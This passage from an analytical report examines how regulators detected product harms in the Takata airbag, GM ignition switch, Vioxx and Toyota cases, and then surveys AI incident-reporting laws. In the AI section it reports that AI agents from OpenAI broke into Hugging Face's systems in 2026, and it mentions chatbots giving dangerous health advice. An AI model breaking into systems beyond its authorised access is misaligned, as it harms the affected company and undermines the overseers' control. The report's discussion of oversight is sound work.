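Poor records made each recall harder. In April 2011 Honda could not account for about 2,400 replacement inflators, so it recalled 833,277 vehicles to be sure of finding them. In June 2014 Takata told carmakers that its records were too incomplete to show for certain which propellant had gone into which inflators, which limited how useful vehicle identification numbers were for tracing defective parts.

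### The inquiry that NHTSA closed

NHTSA had a chance to find the defect in 2009. Nine airbag inflators ruptured that year, all in Hondas, and two of the ruptures killed the driver. On November 2 the agency opened an inquiry, but only into whether Honda's first two recalls had come soon enough and covered enough cars.

The agency rightly asked whether Takata had sold similar inflators to anyone else. Takata replied in December that the metal housing was unique to Honda and that it had used the suspect production process only for Honda's inflators. It also said that it had used the same propellant chemistry in more than 100 million inflators over ten years. In hindsight, this was the most important fact in the letter, but the chemistry seemed irrelevant at the time because Takata was attributing the ruptures to a press.

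NHTSA closed the inquiry on May 6, 2010. Its closing note, *Rupturing Driver's Air Bag Inflators* (2010), gives as reasons that nothing suggested Honda had acted too slowly on the information it received, and that Honda had by then recalled every inflator with propellant from the faulty press. The note's table of complaints, crashes, injuries and deaths contains only zeros, even in the manufacturer's column, although Automotive Fleet (2010) had reported in February that Honda knew of 12 incidents. Later readers of the table would have seen no sign that the defect had hurt people.

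Two weeks after the closure, Takata's lawyer emailed NHTSA to say that the company had found more documents of the kind the agency had requested (Timian and Weinstein 2010, *Takata Response to the IR in RQ09-004*). The lawyer wrote that they contained much the same information as earlier documents, and that Takata had ruled out any other causes considered in them. Timian, the NHTSA official in charge, confirmed that the agency did not need the documents at that point.

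NHTSA had some reason to accept Takata's explanation. It fitted the known cases, and Takata had volunteered to collect extra inflators from outside the recalled range, which looked like diligence. But the agency had no test data of its own and relied entirely on Takata, the inflators' manufacturer, for its account of the cause. In 2015, the U.S. Department of Transportation announced that Takata had been giving NHTSA selective, incomplete or inaccurate data since at least 2009.

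### From six ruptures to a national recall

Between August 2013 and April 2014, NHTSA received three complaints from owners about airbag inflator ruptures in cars that no recall covered. In late May 2014, Takata confirmed all three and told the agency about three more. All six ruptures had happened in Florida or Puerto Rico.

Those two places have about 7% of the population of the United States and its territories. If ruptures were equally likely everywhere, the chance that all six would happen there is

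0.07⁶ ≈ 1 in 8 million

The true figure depends on how many of the affected cars were in each place, but no plausible correction would make the pattern look like coincidence. The locations of the six cases pointed to something in the environment, which the factory theories had not.

On June 10, 2014, at NHTSA's urging, carmakers agreed to replace inflators in Florida, Puerto Rico, Hawaii and the US Virgin Islands. The next day the agency opened a formal investigation. The regional replacements put scarce parts where the danger was greatest, but assumed the danger elsewhere was small. After a driver's inflator ruptured outside the region, NHTSA demanded on November 18 that carmakers recall driver's airbags nationwide.

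Takata refused to declare a national defect, telling the agency in early December that the available data did not support one. Six or seven ruptures were indeed too few to estimate the risk in, say, Ohio, but that also meant they could not show that Ohio was safe. A driver there had no way to limit the damage if Takata was wrong.

In February 2015 NHTSA told Takata it would fine the company $7,000 a day for each of two orders it had not fully answered. On May 18 Takata filed four defect reports, and the national recalls began. The first estimate was nearly 34 million vehicles, but by November NHTSA's count was about 19 million vehicles with 23 million inflators.

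In November 2015 nobody knew exactly why the inflators ruptured, and NHTSA wrote that investigators might never determine the cause. As with the clotting syndrome, regulators acted on the pattern of ruptures before they understood the mechanism. In May 2016 the agency and its expert Harold Blomquist concluded that the likely cause was a combination of time, temperature cycling and exposure to the environment, and that all of Takata's frontal inflators without a drying agent would probably become dangerous eventually. NHTSA ordered Takata to declare the remaining ones defective in stages, ending in December 2019.

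### The consent order and the guilty plea

On November 3, 2015, Takata signed a consent order, an agreement that settles an investigation on terms the regulator can enforce. Takata admitted that in six recalls it had failed to tell NHTSA of a defect within the required five days. The civil penalty was $200 million, with $70 million due in cash and the rest due if Takata broke the terms (NHTSA, 2015).

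The order also shifted the burden of proof to Takata. The company had to show by the end of 2018 that its inflators without a drying agent were safe, and by the end of 2019 that those with one were. Otherwise NHTSA could order it to recall them. Before the order, the agency could insist on a recall only after inflators had ruptured.

Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud in February 2017 and received a $1 billion penalty. *Takata Corporation Pleads Guilty, Sentenced to Pay $1 Billion in Criminal Penalties* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Michigan) describes a scheme from 2000 to 2015 in which Takata gave carmakers false test data. The penalty included $850 million for the carmakers, $125 million for injured people and a $25 million fine. Prosecutors also charged three executives.

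People inside Takata knew about the falsification. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that in 2004 an engineering manager in Michigan complained in writing about colleagues who would "selectively modify" the data. Executives routinely discussed the false reports by email. Takata was still altering test data in 2010, after two recalls and two deaths, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2016). Honda found some of the internal documents and passed them to NHTSA.

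Takata argues in its 2016 report that the processing problem behind the failed tests of 2000 did not cause the later ruptures. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, though it fits what Fraunhofer found about moisture. If Takata had reported its test results honestly, carmakers would still not have learned about damage that takes years to develop, but they would have known that a new propellant had burst canisters on the test bench. Honda and BMW might then have been slower to accept that each of the first ruptures on the road was an anomaly.

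### Firing the recovered inflators

Reports of ruptures could not show how dangerous the inflators were, because they did not show how often an inflator ruptured when it fired. By October 30, 2015, NHTSA had confirmed 99 incidents in which a rupture had allegedly killed or injured someone, or about one for every 230,000 of the 23 million recalled inflators. Most cars never have a serious crash, so most inflators never fire, and this rate understates the risk when one does.

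Laboratories can measure the rupture rate directly. Dealers send back the inflators they replace in recalled cars, and technicians fire them and count the ruptures. To see the advantage, suppose 10,000 cars carry an inflator that ruptures once in every 50 firings, and each year one car in 200 has a crash that sets it off.

| | Inflators fired | Ruptures expected | Chance of seeing no rupture |
|---|---|---|---|
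| One year on the road | 50 | 1 | 36% |
| Laboratory test of 500 returned inflators | 500 | 10 | 0.004% |

A rupture on the road might go unreported, or a doctor might attribute the wounds to the crash, but investigators can count every rupture in the laboratory. They also have almost no background rate to subtract, because a sound inflator should not burst. Since they can trace each part to a particular car, they can compare ruptures by age, climate and type.

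Even if all of the roughly 85 inflators that Takata recovered in 2008 had fired normally, the upper limit on the rupture rate would still have been 3.5% by the rule of three. The returns from outside the recalled range were more useful. Honda's second recall included about 10,000 cars that Takata believed to be safe, purely to check them. Some of their propellant was not dense enough, which led to the third recall. This active surveillance found the gap in the recall without waiting for another driver to be hurt.

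By 2015, tests and ruptures on the road both showed that inflators were more likely to rupture if they were older or had spent years in hot, humid places. Some types of passenger inflator also ruptured less often than others. NHTSA used these differences to decide which cars should get replacement parts first.

| Priority | Cars covered |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly 2008 models and older that had spent time in the hot, humid region, with a recalled driver's inflator or recalled inflators on both sides |
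| 2 | All other cars with a recalled driver's inflator, and cars from the humid region with the passenger types that ruptured more often |
| 3 | Mostly newer cars with only a passenger inflator, either outside the humid region or of a type that ruptured less often |
| 4 | Cars that had already received a new Takata driver's inflator as a temporary repair |

The driver's side ranked high partly because a rupture there is more likely to kill.

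The worst results came from certain 2001–2003 Honda and Acura models, whose inflators had both the factory faults and more than a decade of ageing. Honda, citing NHTSA and Takata, puts their rupture rate as high as 50%. Complaint counts could not have given that figure, because nobody knew how many of these airbags had deployed without rupturing. The cars were among the first Honda had recalled, and NHTSA told owners not to drive them except straight to a dealer.

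Tests of returned inflators measure how they perform now, but the propellant in the remaining cars continues to degrade. The returned parts also come from owners who responded to a recall notice, whose cars may differ from the rest. Most importantly, the results depend on the honesty of whoever runs the tests, so NHTSA hired three Ohio testing organisations to check Takata's results, and ten carmakers jointly paid for their own study. The independent tests largely confirmed the patterns Takata had reported.

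### Recalls before the first rupture

After 2015, testing began to replace ruptures as the trigger for recalls. NHTSA credits test data with one recall expansion, covering 2.7 million inflators. In the clearest example, Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.6 million vehicles worldwide in November 2026. The inflators in these vehicles contain a drying agent, unlike those in all the fatal cases so far.

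Neither Honda nor Toyota knew of any rupture, crash or injury in the affected vehicles. According to NHTSA, independent groups had analysed inflators and simulated how the propellant degrades, and the two carmakers had seen early evidence of a risk in some of their cars. Honda's recall covers 810,592 vehicles, most of them 2012 and 2013 models, in 14 states and territories with heat, humidity or large temperature swings. Toyota's American total is 314,029, according to Potter's *Honda And Toyota Recall 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Risk*.

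The recall may have been necessary even though there were no ruptures. If one car in 200 fires its airbag each year, the 1.12 million American cars would produce about 5,600 firings a year. By the rule of three, a year without a rupture would put the risk below about 1 in 1,900 firings, provided that people noticed and reported every rupture. That is far below the rate in the old Hondas, but the same inflators could be more dangerous in five years, because the drying agent may only have delayed the damage.

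A recall based on a forecast will probably replace many inflators that would have worked. The forecast is also hard to check afterwards because the recall removes the inflators from cars, although technicians can fire the returned ones. But the old approach of waiting for ruptures took more than a decade to lead to a national recall. NHTSA says that other carmakers are continuing their own tests.

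### Getting the cars repaired

A recall protects a driver only after someone replaces the defective part. NHTSA had confirmed seven American deaths when it ordered faster repairs in November 2015. The count was 16 in January 2020, 18 a year later, and at least 28 by late 2026. Three-quarters of the known deaths came to light after the regulator had found the defect and ordered carmakers to speed up repairs.

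The first obstacle was a shortage of replacement parts. Takata made about 85,000 replacement kits a week in October 2014. A year later it could make up to 850,000 inflators a month, but at that rate replacing 23 million would have taken 27 months, even if Takata had sent every one to the United States. Carmakers turned to three of Takata's competitors, which by October 2015 were scheduled to supply about 70% of the replacement inflators. In the meantime, some drivers received new Takata inflators of the same design. These were safer at first because they had not had time to degrade, but the cars needed a second repair later.

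By October 2016, repairs had reached 11.4 million of the 28.8 million recalled inflators, or 40%, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics. NHTSA had set a deadline of December 2017 for most of the cars in its first plan. Two years after that deadline, completion rates still varied widely among carmakers. NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2020) shows that 11 had completed at least 70% of their repairs in the main priority groups, four of them had reached 80%, and only one had passed 90%.

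NHTSA reported that by January 2021 carmakers had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million of the 67 million inflators, leaving about 17 million. Some carmakers have since come much closer to finishing. In February 2026 FCA, which makes Chryslers and Dodges, reported that it had replaced more than 6.6 million inflators and that about 225,000 of its vehicles still needed repairs.

Recall letters do not reach every driver. Honda (2016) described a fatal crash in Riverside County, California, in a car included in the first recall, in 2008. Honda had sent more than 20 notices to the car's registered owners over nearly eight years, but according to its records the inflator was never replaced. Old cars change hands often, so the carmaker may no longer know who is driving them. The inflators most likely to rupture are therefore in the cars whose drivers are hardest to find.

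On December 1, 2026, Eric Green, the trustee of a fund that compensates victims, wrote to officials in 56 states and territories proposing that drivers have to complete any Takata repair before they can renew a registration, pass a safety inspection or transfer ownership. Officials already have the current owner's details at those points, and the repair is free. EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* describes the plan but names no state that had adopted it.

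## How well the reporting systems have performed

A reporting system can miss a harm, detect it late, or raise an alarm over a harmless product. Researchers have measured delays fairly well and false alarms less well. Misses are much harder to count, because some harms remain undiscovered.

### Warnings and withdrawals

Spontaneous reports remain a leading source of new drug warnings. In *Evaluation of FDA safety-related drug label changes in 2010*, Lester, Neyarapally and colleagues (2013) reviewed the FDA's internal files on 371 drugs. Reports contributed to 52% of the label changes. Clinical trials contributed to 16%, according to *The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa*. That paper also cites a study of the FDA's decisions in 2009, in which reports were the main basis for 57% of new safety actions and 76% of new boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on an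 American label.

These warnings often come late. In Lester's sample, the median time from a drug's approval to its 2010 label change was 11 years. That overstates how long a new harm typically goes undetected, because the sample includes old drugs whose labels had probably changed several times already. HealthDay's *Postmarket safety events for 32 percent of novel therapeutics* describes a study of the 222 new drugs the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By early 2017, 32% of them had led to a boxed warning, a public safety notice or a withdrawal. The median time from approval to the first of these events was 4.2 years.

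Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, traced drugs that at least one country withdrew between 1953 and 2013.

| Median delay | All 462 drugs | Drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first published report of the harm | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
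| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

For a quarter of the withdrawn drugs launched after 1960, at least eight years passed between the first report and the first withdrawal. First reports have come sooner for newer drugs, but some of that improvement comes from how the drugs were selected. A drug launched in 2005 could be counted only if a country withdrew it within about nine years, which makes first reports for recent drugs look faster. Earlier reports did not lead to faster withdrawals.

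For 71% of the withdrawn drugs, the best evidence available before withdrawal was case reports. The share fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched from 2000 to 2008, although the last group contains only 26 drugs. Regulators withdrew 43 of the drugs worldwide, but 179 in only one country. In each of those 179 cases, either one regulator overreacted or the others left a harmful drug on sale, and case reports alone are rarely enough to tell which.

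### How many signals are real

The share of alarms that turn out to be right depends on the stage at which they are counted. In the test of the EU's database described earlier, about a tenth of the raw statistical alerts matched a known reaction. Reviewers then discard most of these alerts. According to the trade publication Citeline, officials assessed 26,000 potential signals in the six years after the EU strengthened its system in 2012, and EMA's safety committee issued 453 recommendations, or about one for every 57 potential signals.

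The FDA publishes a much shorter list of signals that its staff already consider worth pursuing. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) counts 603 of them from 2008 to 2019. By the end of 2021 the agency had resolved 413, and it acted on 322 of those (78%), nearly always by changing the drug's label.

That figure shows how often the FDA was convinced by its own signals, but not how often the signals were right. The researchers looked for outside confirmation of the signals from 2014 and 2015. They found relevant published research on 57 resolved signals, and in 17 cases (30%) at least one study supported what the FDA had done. The FDA's Sentinel System had assessed four of the signals, and none of those assessments supported the agency's action.

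This does not mean that 70% of the warnings were wrong. Most of the publications were case reports, which can seldom confirm or refute a warning, and the FDA may have had evidence it did not publish. There is also no agreed test of a true signal, as *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* points out. American law allows a new warning when there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association", and the FDA decides what is reasonable. A low standard of evidence makes sense for a line on a label, which does little harm if it is wrong, but less sense for a withdrawal, which may take a useful drug away from patients who need it.

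### Audits of the vehicle defects office

Vehicle regulation seems to have no equivalent of these studies, but the US Department of Transportation (DOT) inspector general audits NHTSA. Safety Research & Strategies (2016), a consultancy that often criticises NHTSA, counted seven critical assessments of the agency since 2002.

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts To Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015) describes how NHTSA's defects office screened complaints. In 2014 the office received nearly 78,000 complaints, or about 330 per working day, and one employee did the first reading of all of them. He spent half his time on other duties, which left about 45 seconds per complaint. He passed about 10% of them to eight specialists. He estimated that owners had named the wrong part in 50% to 75% of complaints.

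The manufacturers' quarterly data did not make up for this. Federal rules offered 24 categories for vehicles with perhaps 15,000 components, and each company decided which to use. NHTSA staff told the auditors that some companies wrote phrases such as "strange odor" to avoid reporting a fire. One manufacturer left out about 1,700 claims of death and injury. The office had asked the company about inconsistencies in 2011 or 2012, but took no action until the company admitted the omission in 2014. NHTSA had never used its power to inspect manufacturers' records.

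The office ran several statistical tests on the data but did not consistently work out what results to expect if there were no defect. Without that baseline, it could not tell a real trend from chance. The staff who interpreted the results had no training in statistics.

About 70% of the investigations the office opened in 2011 and 2012 led to a recall. A rate that high could reflect good detection, but it could also mean that the office set its threshold for opening investigations too high. Officials told the auditors that they preferred cases likely to end in a recall, and one feared losing credibility with manufacturers if too many investigations ended without one. In 2013 the office turned down 32 of 56 proposals to investigate cars and other light vehicles, and it documented no reason for 18 of those rejections.

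A year later, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) reported that NHTSA's defect investigation office had written a training plan in response to an earlier audit but had not carried it out. In its next full audit of the office's investigations, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process for Safety* (2023), the Inspector General found that 26 of 27 investigations sampled from 2018 and 2019 had missed the investigation office's own deadlines, as had 7 of 8 from 2021.

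| Type of investigation | Target | Average time open, 2018–2019 sample | Average time open, 2021 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | 120 days | 617 days | 296 days |
| Engineering analysis, the more detailed stage | 365 days | 1,001 days | 307 days (one case) |

The later figures look better partly because the auditors had followed the 2021 investigations for less time. Half of those were still open at the time of the count, as were 11 of the 27 older investigations.

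The auditors also looked at 182 possible defects that the office was reviewing in September 2021. Staff had not recorded a priority score for 41% of them, including some that involved fires and fuel leaks. The staff grew from 54 to 88 between 2016 and 2021, but the office was opening no more investigations than before.

The office seems to screen complaints more thoroughly than it once did. In 2019 it judged that 43% of about 75,000 complaints needed a closer look. It also argues that counting investigations understates its work, because manufacturers often recall cars after informal talks, before the office opens a case. It oversaw 966 recalls in 2019.

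In July 2025 the inspector general also found that NHTSA's Special Crash Investigations Program, which examines individual crashes in depth, lacked adequate procedures in key areas. In March 2026 the department's acting inspector general was still telling Congress that data collection needed to improve (Behm 2026, *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*). In 2007 the programme's investigators had come close to finding one of the worst defects in American cars.

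### The General Motors ignition switch

In several small cars made by General Motors (GM), the ignition key turned too easily. A knock from the driver's knee or a heavy key ring could move it from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. This shut off the engine, power steering and power brakes, and cut power to the airbags, so they did not open in a crash.

GM began its recall in February 2014 and eventually recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States for the fault. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

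Between 2003 and the recall, NHTSA received 9,266 complaints from owners of these cars, and GM sent it about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 reports of death or injury. Some of them described the defect exactly. In 2003 the driver of a Saturn Ion reported that the engine had shut off three times when a knee hit the keys. NHTSA's contractors filed the complaint under headlight switches. In 2005 the owner of a Chevrolet Cobalt sent the agency a copy of a letter to GM saying that a service manager had reproduced the fault with his own knee.

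GM filed one field report about the ignition switch in the engine cooling category, another in electrical faults, and a service bulletin on the problem in steering. The fatal crashes appeared in the data as airbags that had failed to open. Anyone who searched a single category would have found only part of the pattern.

In February 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper investigating a fatal Cobalt crash concluded that the ignition switch had probably disabled the airbags. He had noted that the switch was in the accessory position, and he found five complaints on NHTSA's public website about Cobalt ignitions that switched off on the road. Two NHTSA employees read his report that year, and neither recorded the connection. NHTSA's own crash investigators also listed the switch as a possible cause, but the defects office told the auditors that its staff had not reviewed the investigators' report.

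In September 2007 an office staff member proposed an investigation of airbags in the Cobalt and the Ion, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and 4 deaths. A panel rejected the proposal in November. Its members believed the airbags had not deployed because the drivers were not wearing seat belts and the cars had left the road. An airbag specialist added that the two models had about as many complaints of this kind as similar cars.

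The specialist's comparison was sensible and resembled the reporting ratios used for drugs, but it used the wrong category. Airbags are designed not to deploy in many crashes, and owners complain anyway, so every model has a high background rate of these complaints. An engine stall followed by a crash in which the airbags didn't deploy would have been far more distinctive. If the office had counted only crashes with both problems, as regulators later did with clots and low platelets, the Cobalt would probably have stood out.

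The panel asked the person who wrote the proposal to watch for new cases, but that employee left in 2008 and nobody took over. When a colleague raised the matter again in 2010, the airbag specialist found that the complaint rate was falling, and the office dropped it. In 2012 GM began sending documents in a newer file format that NHTSA's sorting software could not read. As a result, staff reviewed only one of 13 relevant field reports before the recall.

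GM knew more than NHTSA did. Its engineers were discussing the problem by 2005. In 2015 the company admitted to prosecutors that it had failed to disclose the defect from the spring of 2012 until February 2014, and it forfeited $900 million. The defect came to light because Lance Cooper, a lawyer for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt, obtained GM's documents and questioned its engineers under oath.

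Even the death toll depends on the case definition. GM at first counted 13 deaths because it included only head-on collisions in which the front airbags had not opened. In one crash that killed two women, it counted the one in the front seat but not the one in the back. The fund used broader criteria but still rejected more than 90% of claims.

### Rofecoxib and the ordinary heart attack

Merck began selling the arthritis painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx in 1999, promising that it was gentler on the stomach than older drugs. It raised the risk of heart attack. Better reporting would not have exposed this harm, because spontaneous reports rarely reveal that a drug is causing more cases of a common illness.

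The first strong evidence came from VIGOR, a trial that Merck had run to study stomach bleeding. About 4,000 patients took a high dose of rofecoxib and about 4,000 took naproxen, an older painkiller. By the final count, 20 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. If the two drugs carried equal risk, the chance of a result at least this unfavourable to rofecoxib would be about 1 in 1,300.

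But the trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. Naproxen could account for the whole difference only if it prevented 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. The FDA added the findings to the label in 2002, and the drug stayed on sale.

A second trial, APPROVe, settled the question, again by accident. Merck was testing whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the colon, and this time it compared the drug with a placebo in about 2,600 people. There were 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 0.78 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

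Studies of medical records also linked rofecoxib to heart disease. In 2002 Wayne Ray and colleagues found that new users of high doses in Tennessee's Medicaid programme had nearly twice the usual risk of serious heart disease. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues later studied the records of 1.4 million patients in California. Rofecoxib users were 1.59 times as likely to develop serious heart disease as users of celecoxib, a similar drug (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.32). Graham's team estimated that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases in the United States. The estimate is rough because it applies the trials' risk ratios to national prescription counts, but even a tenth as many cases would far exceed the harm from GM's switches.

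Routine monitoring of records might have found this much sooner. By Kulldorff and Silva's averages, weekly checks on a product that doubles a risk raise an alert once coincidence would have produced about 8.9 cases. At the placebo group's rate, that takes

8.87 / 0.0078 ≈ 1,140 patient-years

Millions of people took the drug, so a modest health system could have reached that total within months. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that analysts knew the true background rate and that the extra risk began at once. In APPROVe, the extra risk became apparent only after about 18 months. Patients who received a stomach-friendly painkiller may also have been frailer than average. Above all, someone would have had to choose to monitor heart attacks.

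Similarly, the diabetes drug rosiglitazone received its boxed warning about heart problems because of pooled clinical trials, not a surge of reports.

### Toyota and the flood of complaints

In August 2009 an off-duty California highway patrol officer and three members of his family died near San Diego when their borrowed Lexus, a Toyota brand, accelerated out of control. Investigators concluded that a wrong-sized floor mat had trapped the accelerator pedal. Over the following months Toyota recalled millions of cars, some because of their mats and others because of pedals that could stick.

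The number of deaths that people blamed on sudden acceleration in Toyotas then rose from 52 in early 2010 to 89 by mid-May, among more than 6,200 complaints dating back to 2000. Toyotas cannot have become so much more dangerous in a few months, so stimulated reporting of old crashes probably accounts for most of the increase.

Many owners suspected the electronic throttle, which uses a computer to control the engine's air supply. At Congress's request, NHTSA brought in engineers from NASA. They examined the software, exposed cars to electromagnetic interference and inspected vehicles whose owners had complained. In February 2011 they reported finding no electronic fault capable of causing the dangerous high-speed incidents.

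NHTSA also read the data recorders of 58 Toyotas whose drivers had reported sudden acceleration before a crash. In most cases the recorder showed no braking, which suggested that the driver had pressed the accelerator by mistake. The agency concluded that floor mats, sticking pedals and driver error explained the incidents, and that publicity had caused much of the rise in complaints. The inspector general's office found in 2011 that NHTSA had followed its procedures in the case.

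NASA's engineers added that their failure to find an electronic cause did not prove that none existed. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a 2007 crash of a Camry that killed one woman and injured another. Michael Barr, a software expert who had spent months reviewing Toyota's code for the plaintiffs, testified that a corrupted bit of memory could stop the part of the program that controlled the throttle and disable some of its safeguards. He said that NASA had wrongly believed the car's main processor had hardware protection against such errors, and that the data recorder could record the driver's actions incorrectly.

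Toyota disputed this and settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. Barr's evidence shows that the failure was possible, but not how often it happened, if it ever did, because a corrupted bit disappears when the car restarts. Safety Research & Strategies was still not convinced by the official inquiry and titled one of its critiques "How NHTSA and NASA Gamed the Toyota Data". Mats, pedals and driver error probably explain most of the incidents, but a rare software fault remains possible.

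The underlying complaint could be valid despite the surge of publicity. In 2014 Toyota forfeited $1.2 billion for what the DOT Office of Inspector General called intentionally concealing information on vehicle defects from NHTSA. The case concerned the mats and pedals, not the software.

### What separated the successes from the failures

The three failures differ from each other, and from the two cases in earlier sections, in ways that a table makes easier to see.

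| Case | Distinctive injury | Known exposure | Test of cause | Someone obliged to look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clots after vaccination | Yes | Yes, doses by age and sex | Antibody test | Yes, FDA doctors read reports daily |
| Takata airbags | Yes, metal fragments | Cars, but not airbag firings | Firing returned inflators | Mainly Takata itself, until 2014 |
| GM ignition switch | Only if combined with a stalled engine | Yes, cars sold | Knocking the key | Nobody after 2008 |
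| Rofecoxib | No | Roughly, from prescriptions | Randomised trial | Nobody had to run a heart trial |
| Toyota acceleration | No, it resembles driver error | Yes, cars sold | Good for mats and pedals, poor for software | Yes, once Congress intervened |

Regulators had a fair idea of exposure in all five cases, so knowing exposure cannot explain why some went better than others. It matters mostly for measuring a risk, and much less for noticing one. A distinctive injury helps people notice a risk, but it did not prevent a long delay in the Takata case, because the company that received the evidence had reasons to explain it away. A test of cause can settle an argument quickly, but only if somebody runs it. In GM's case, a service manager ran one with his knee in 2005, nearly nine years before the recall.

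Across five famous cases, the most consistent difference is whether someone independent of the manufacturer was responsible for following a pattern until it was explained. Harms that nobody noticed might lead to a different conclusion. For an ordinary illness such as a heart attack, that responsibility includes running a study. After rofecoxib, Congress gave the FDA the power in 2007 to order companies to carry out safety studies and trials of drugs already on sale, and told the agency to build the record-searching network that became Sentinel.

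## Reporting of AI failures by users, companies and regulators

Regulators have pooled reports of harm from drugs and cars for decades. For AI, volunteers and research groups still do most of this work, largely using news stories. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had passed laws that specifically require companies to report AI incidents.

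### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan, and Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act treats as a "systemic risk". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply only to the few companies that develop the most advanced models.

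| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | No |
| EU, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | The same | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | No |
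| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's emergency office | Catastrophic harm, some security breaches, loss of control over a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No, but the state will compile anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE (from 2027) | Large developers of frontier models, to the state | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | No |

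Article 73 will probably have little effect for another year. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the main group and to August 2028 for the rest (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Until those rules apply, few companies will have a high-risk system to report on. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only bought itself time.

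The duties on general-purpose models already apply, and had a prominent test in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI filed a serious-incident report, but lawyers and consultants disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, thinks the Act may not have required the report. The answer is unclear because a break-in that injures nobody and disrupts no critical infrastructure meets the Act's definition of a serious incident only if it breaches fundamental rights law or seriously harms property.

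*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU, and what the companies have changed in response. It also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups warned that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them. NHTSA had the same weakness in 2009, when it relied on Takata to explain why airbags were bursting.

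These laws are better suited to a single dramatic failure than to a rare harm spread over millions of users. California's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. If a chatbot contributed to 200 deaths in 200 separate conversations, none of them would meet that threshold. The EU's definition includes a single death, but Article 73 requires a report only once the company has established that its system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have done so. Drug companies must report serious and unexpected harms whether or not they believe the drug was responsible.

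Secrecy is another limitation. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports under the two EU duties go to different bodies, none of which has a mandate to combine or publish them. The Wisconsin trooper who connected a fatal crash to GM's ignition switch did so partly because he could read other owners' complaints on a public website.

### Incidents collected from the news

The largest public collections of AI incidents draw on news reports. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and groups reports about the same event. By October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which automatically collects AI-related headlines from around the world.

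An entry in these collections describes a news event, which often isn't a product failure. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an entry about police in New Orleans who used banned facial recognition software. The harm came from how the police used the software, and the entry would exist even if the software had worked perfectly. Comparing how often two model versions fail requires many reports tied to each version, which news stories rarely provide.

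The news also favours sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or private harms. A rise in entries can therefore mean that AI systems have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists have become more interested in them. Readers easily overlook the difference between these explanations. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database wrote in a blog post that fraud using deepfakes, or AI-generated imitations of real people, was "now a default business model". Four days later *The Guardian* attributed the finding to a "study" in a headline.

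AI medical devices are an exception because older rules already cover them. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries involving any medical device to the FDA, and doctors and patients may report them voluntarily. Gailmard and colleagues recommend using these channels to report AI failures in medicine instead of building new ones.

Much medical use of AI takes place outside approved devices, however. Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey in which 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information, twice the share in 2024. About 72% of them had used ChatGPT, and only 15% had used a product from a healthcare provider. As of May 2026 the FDA had not approved any chatbot to treat a mental health disorder, so when a chatbot gives a depressed user dangerous advice, usually no device manufacturer has a duty to report it.

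### Self-driving cars, where exposure is known

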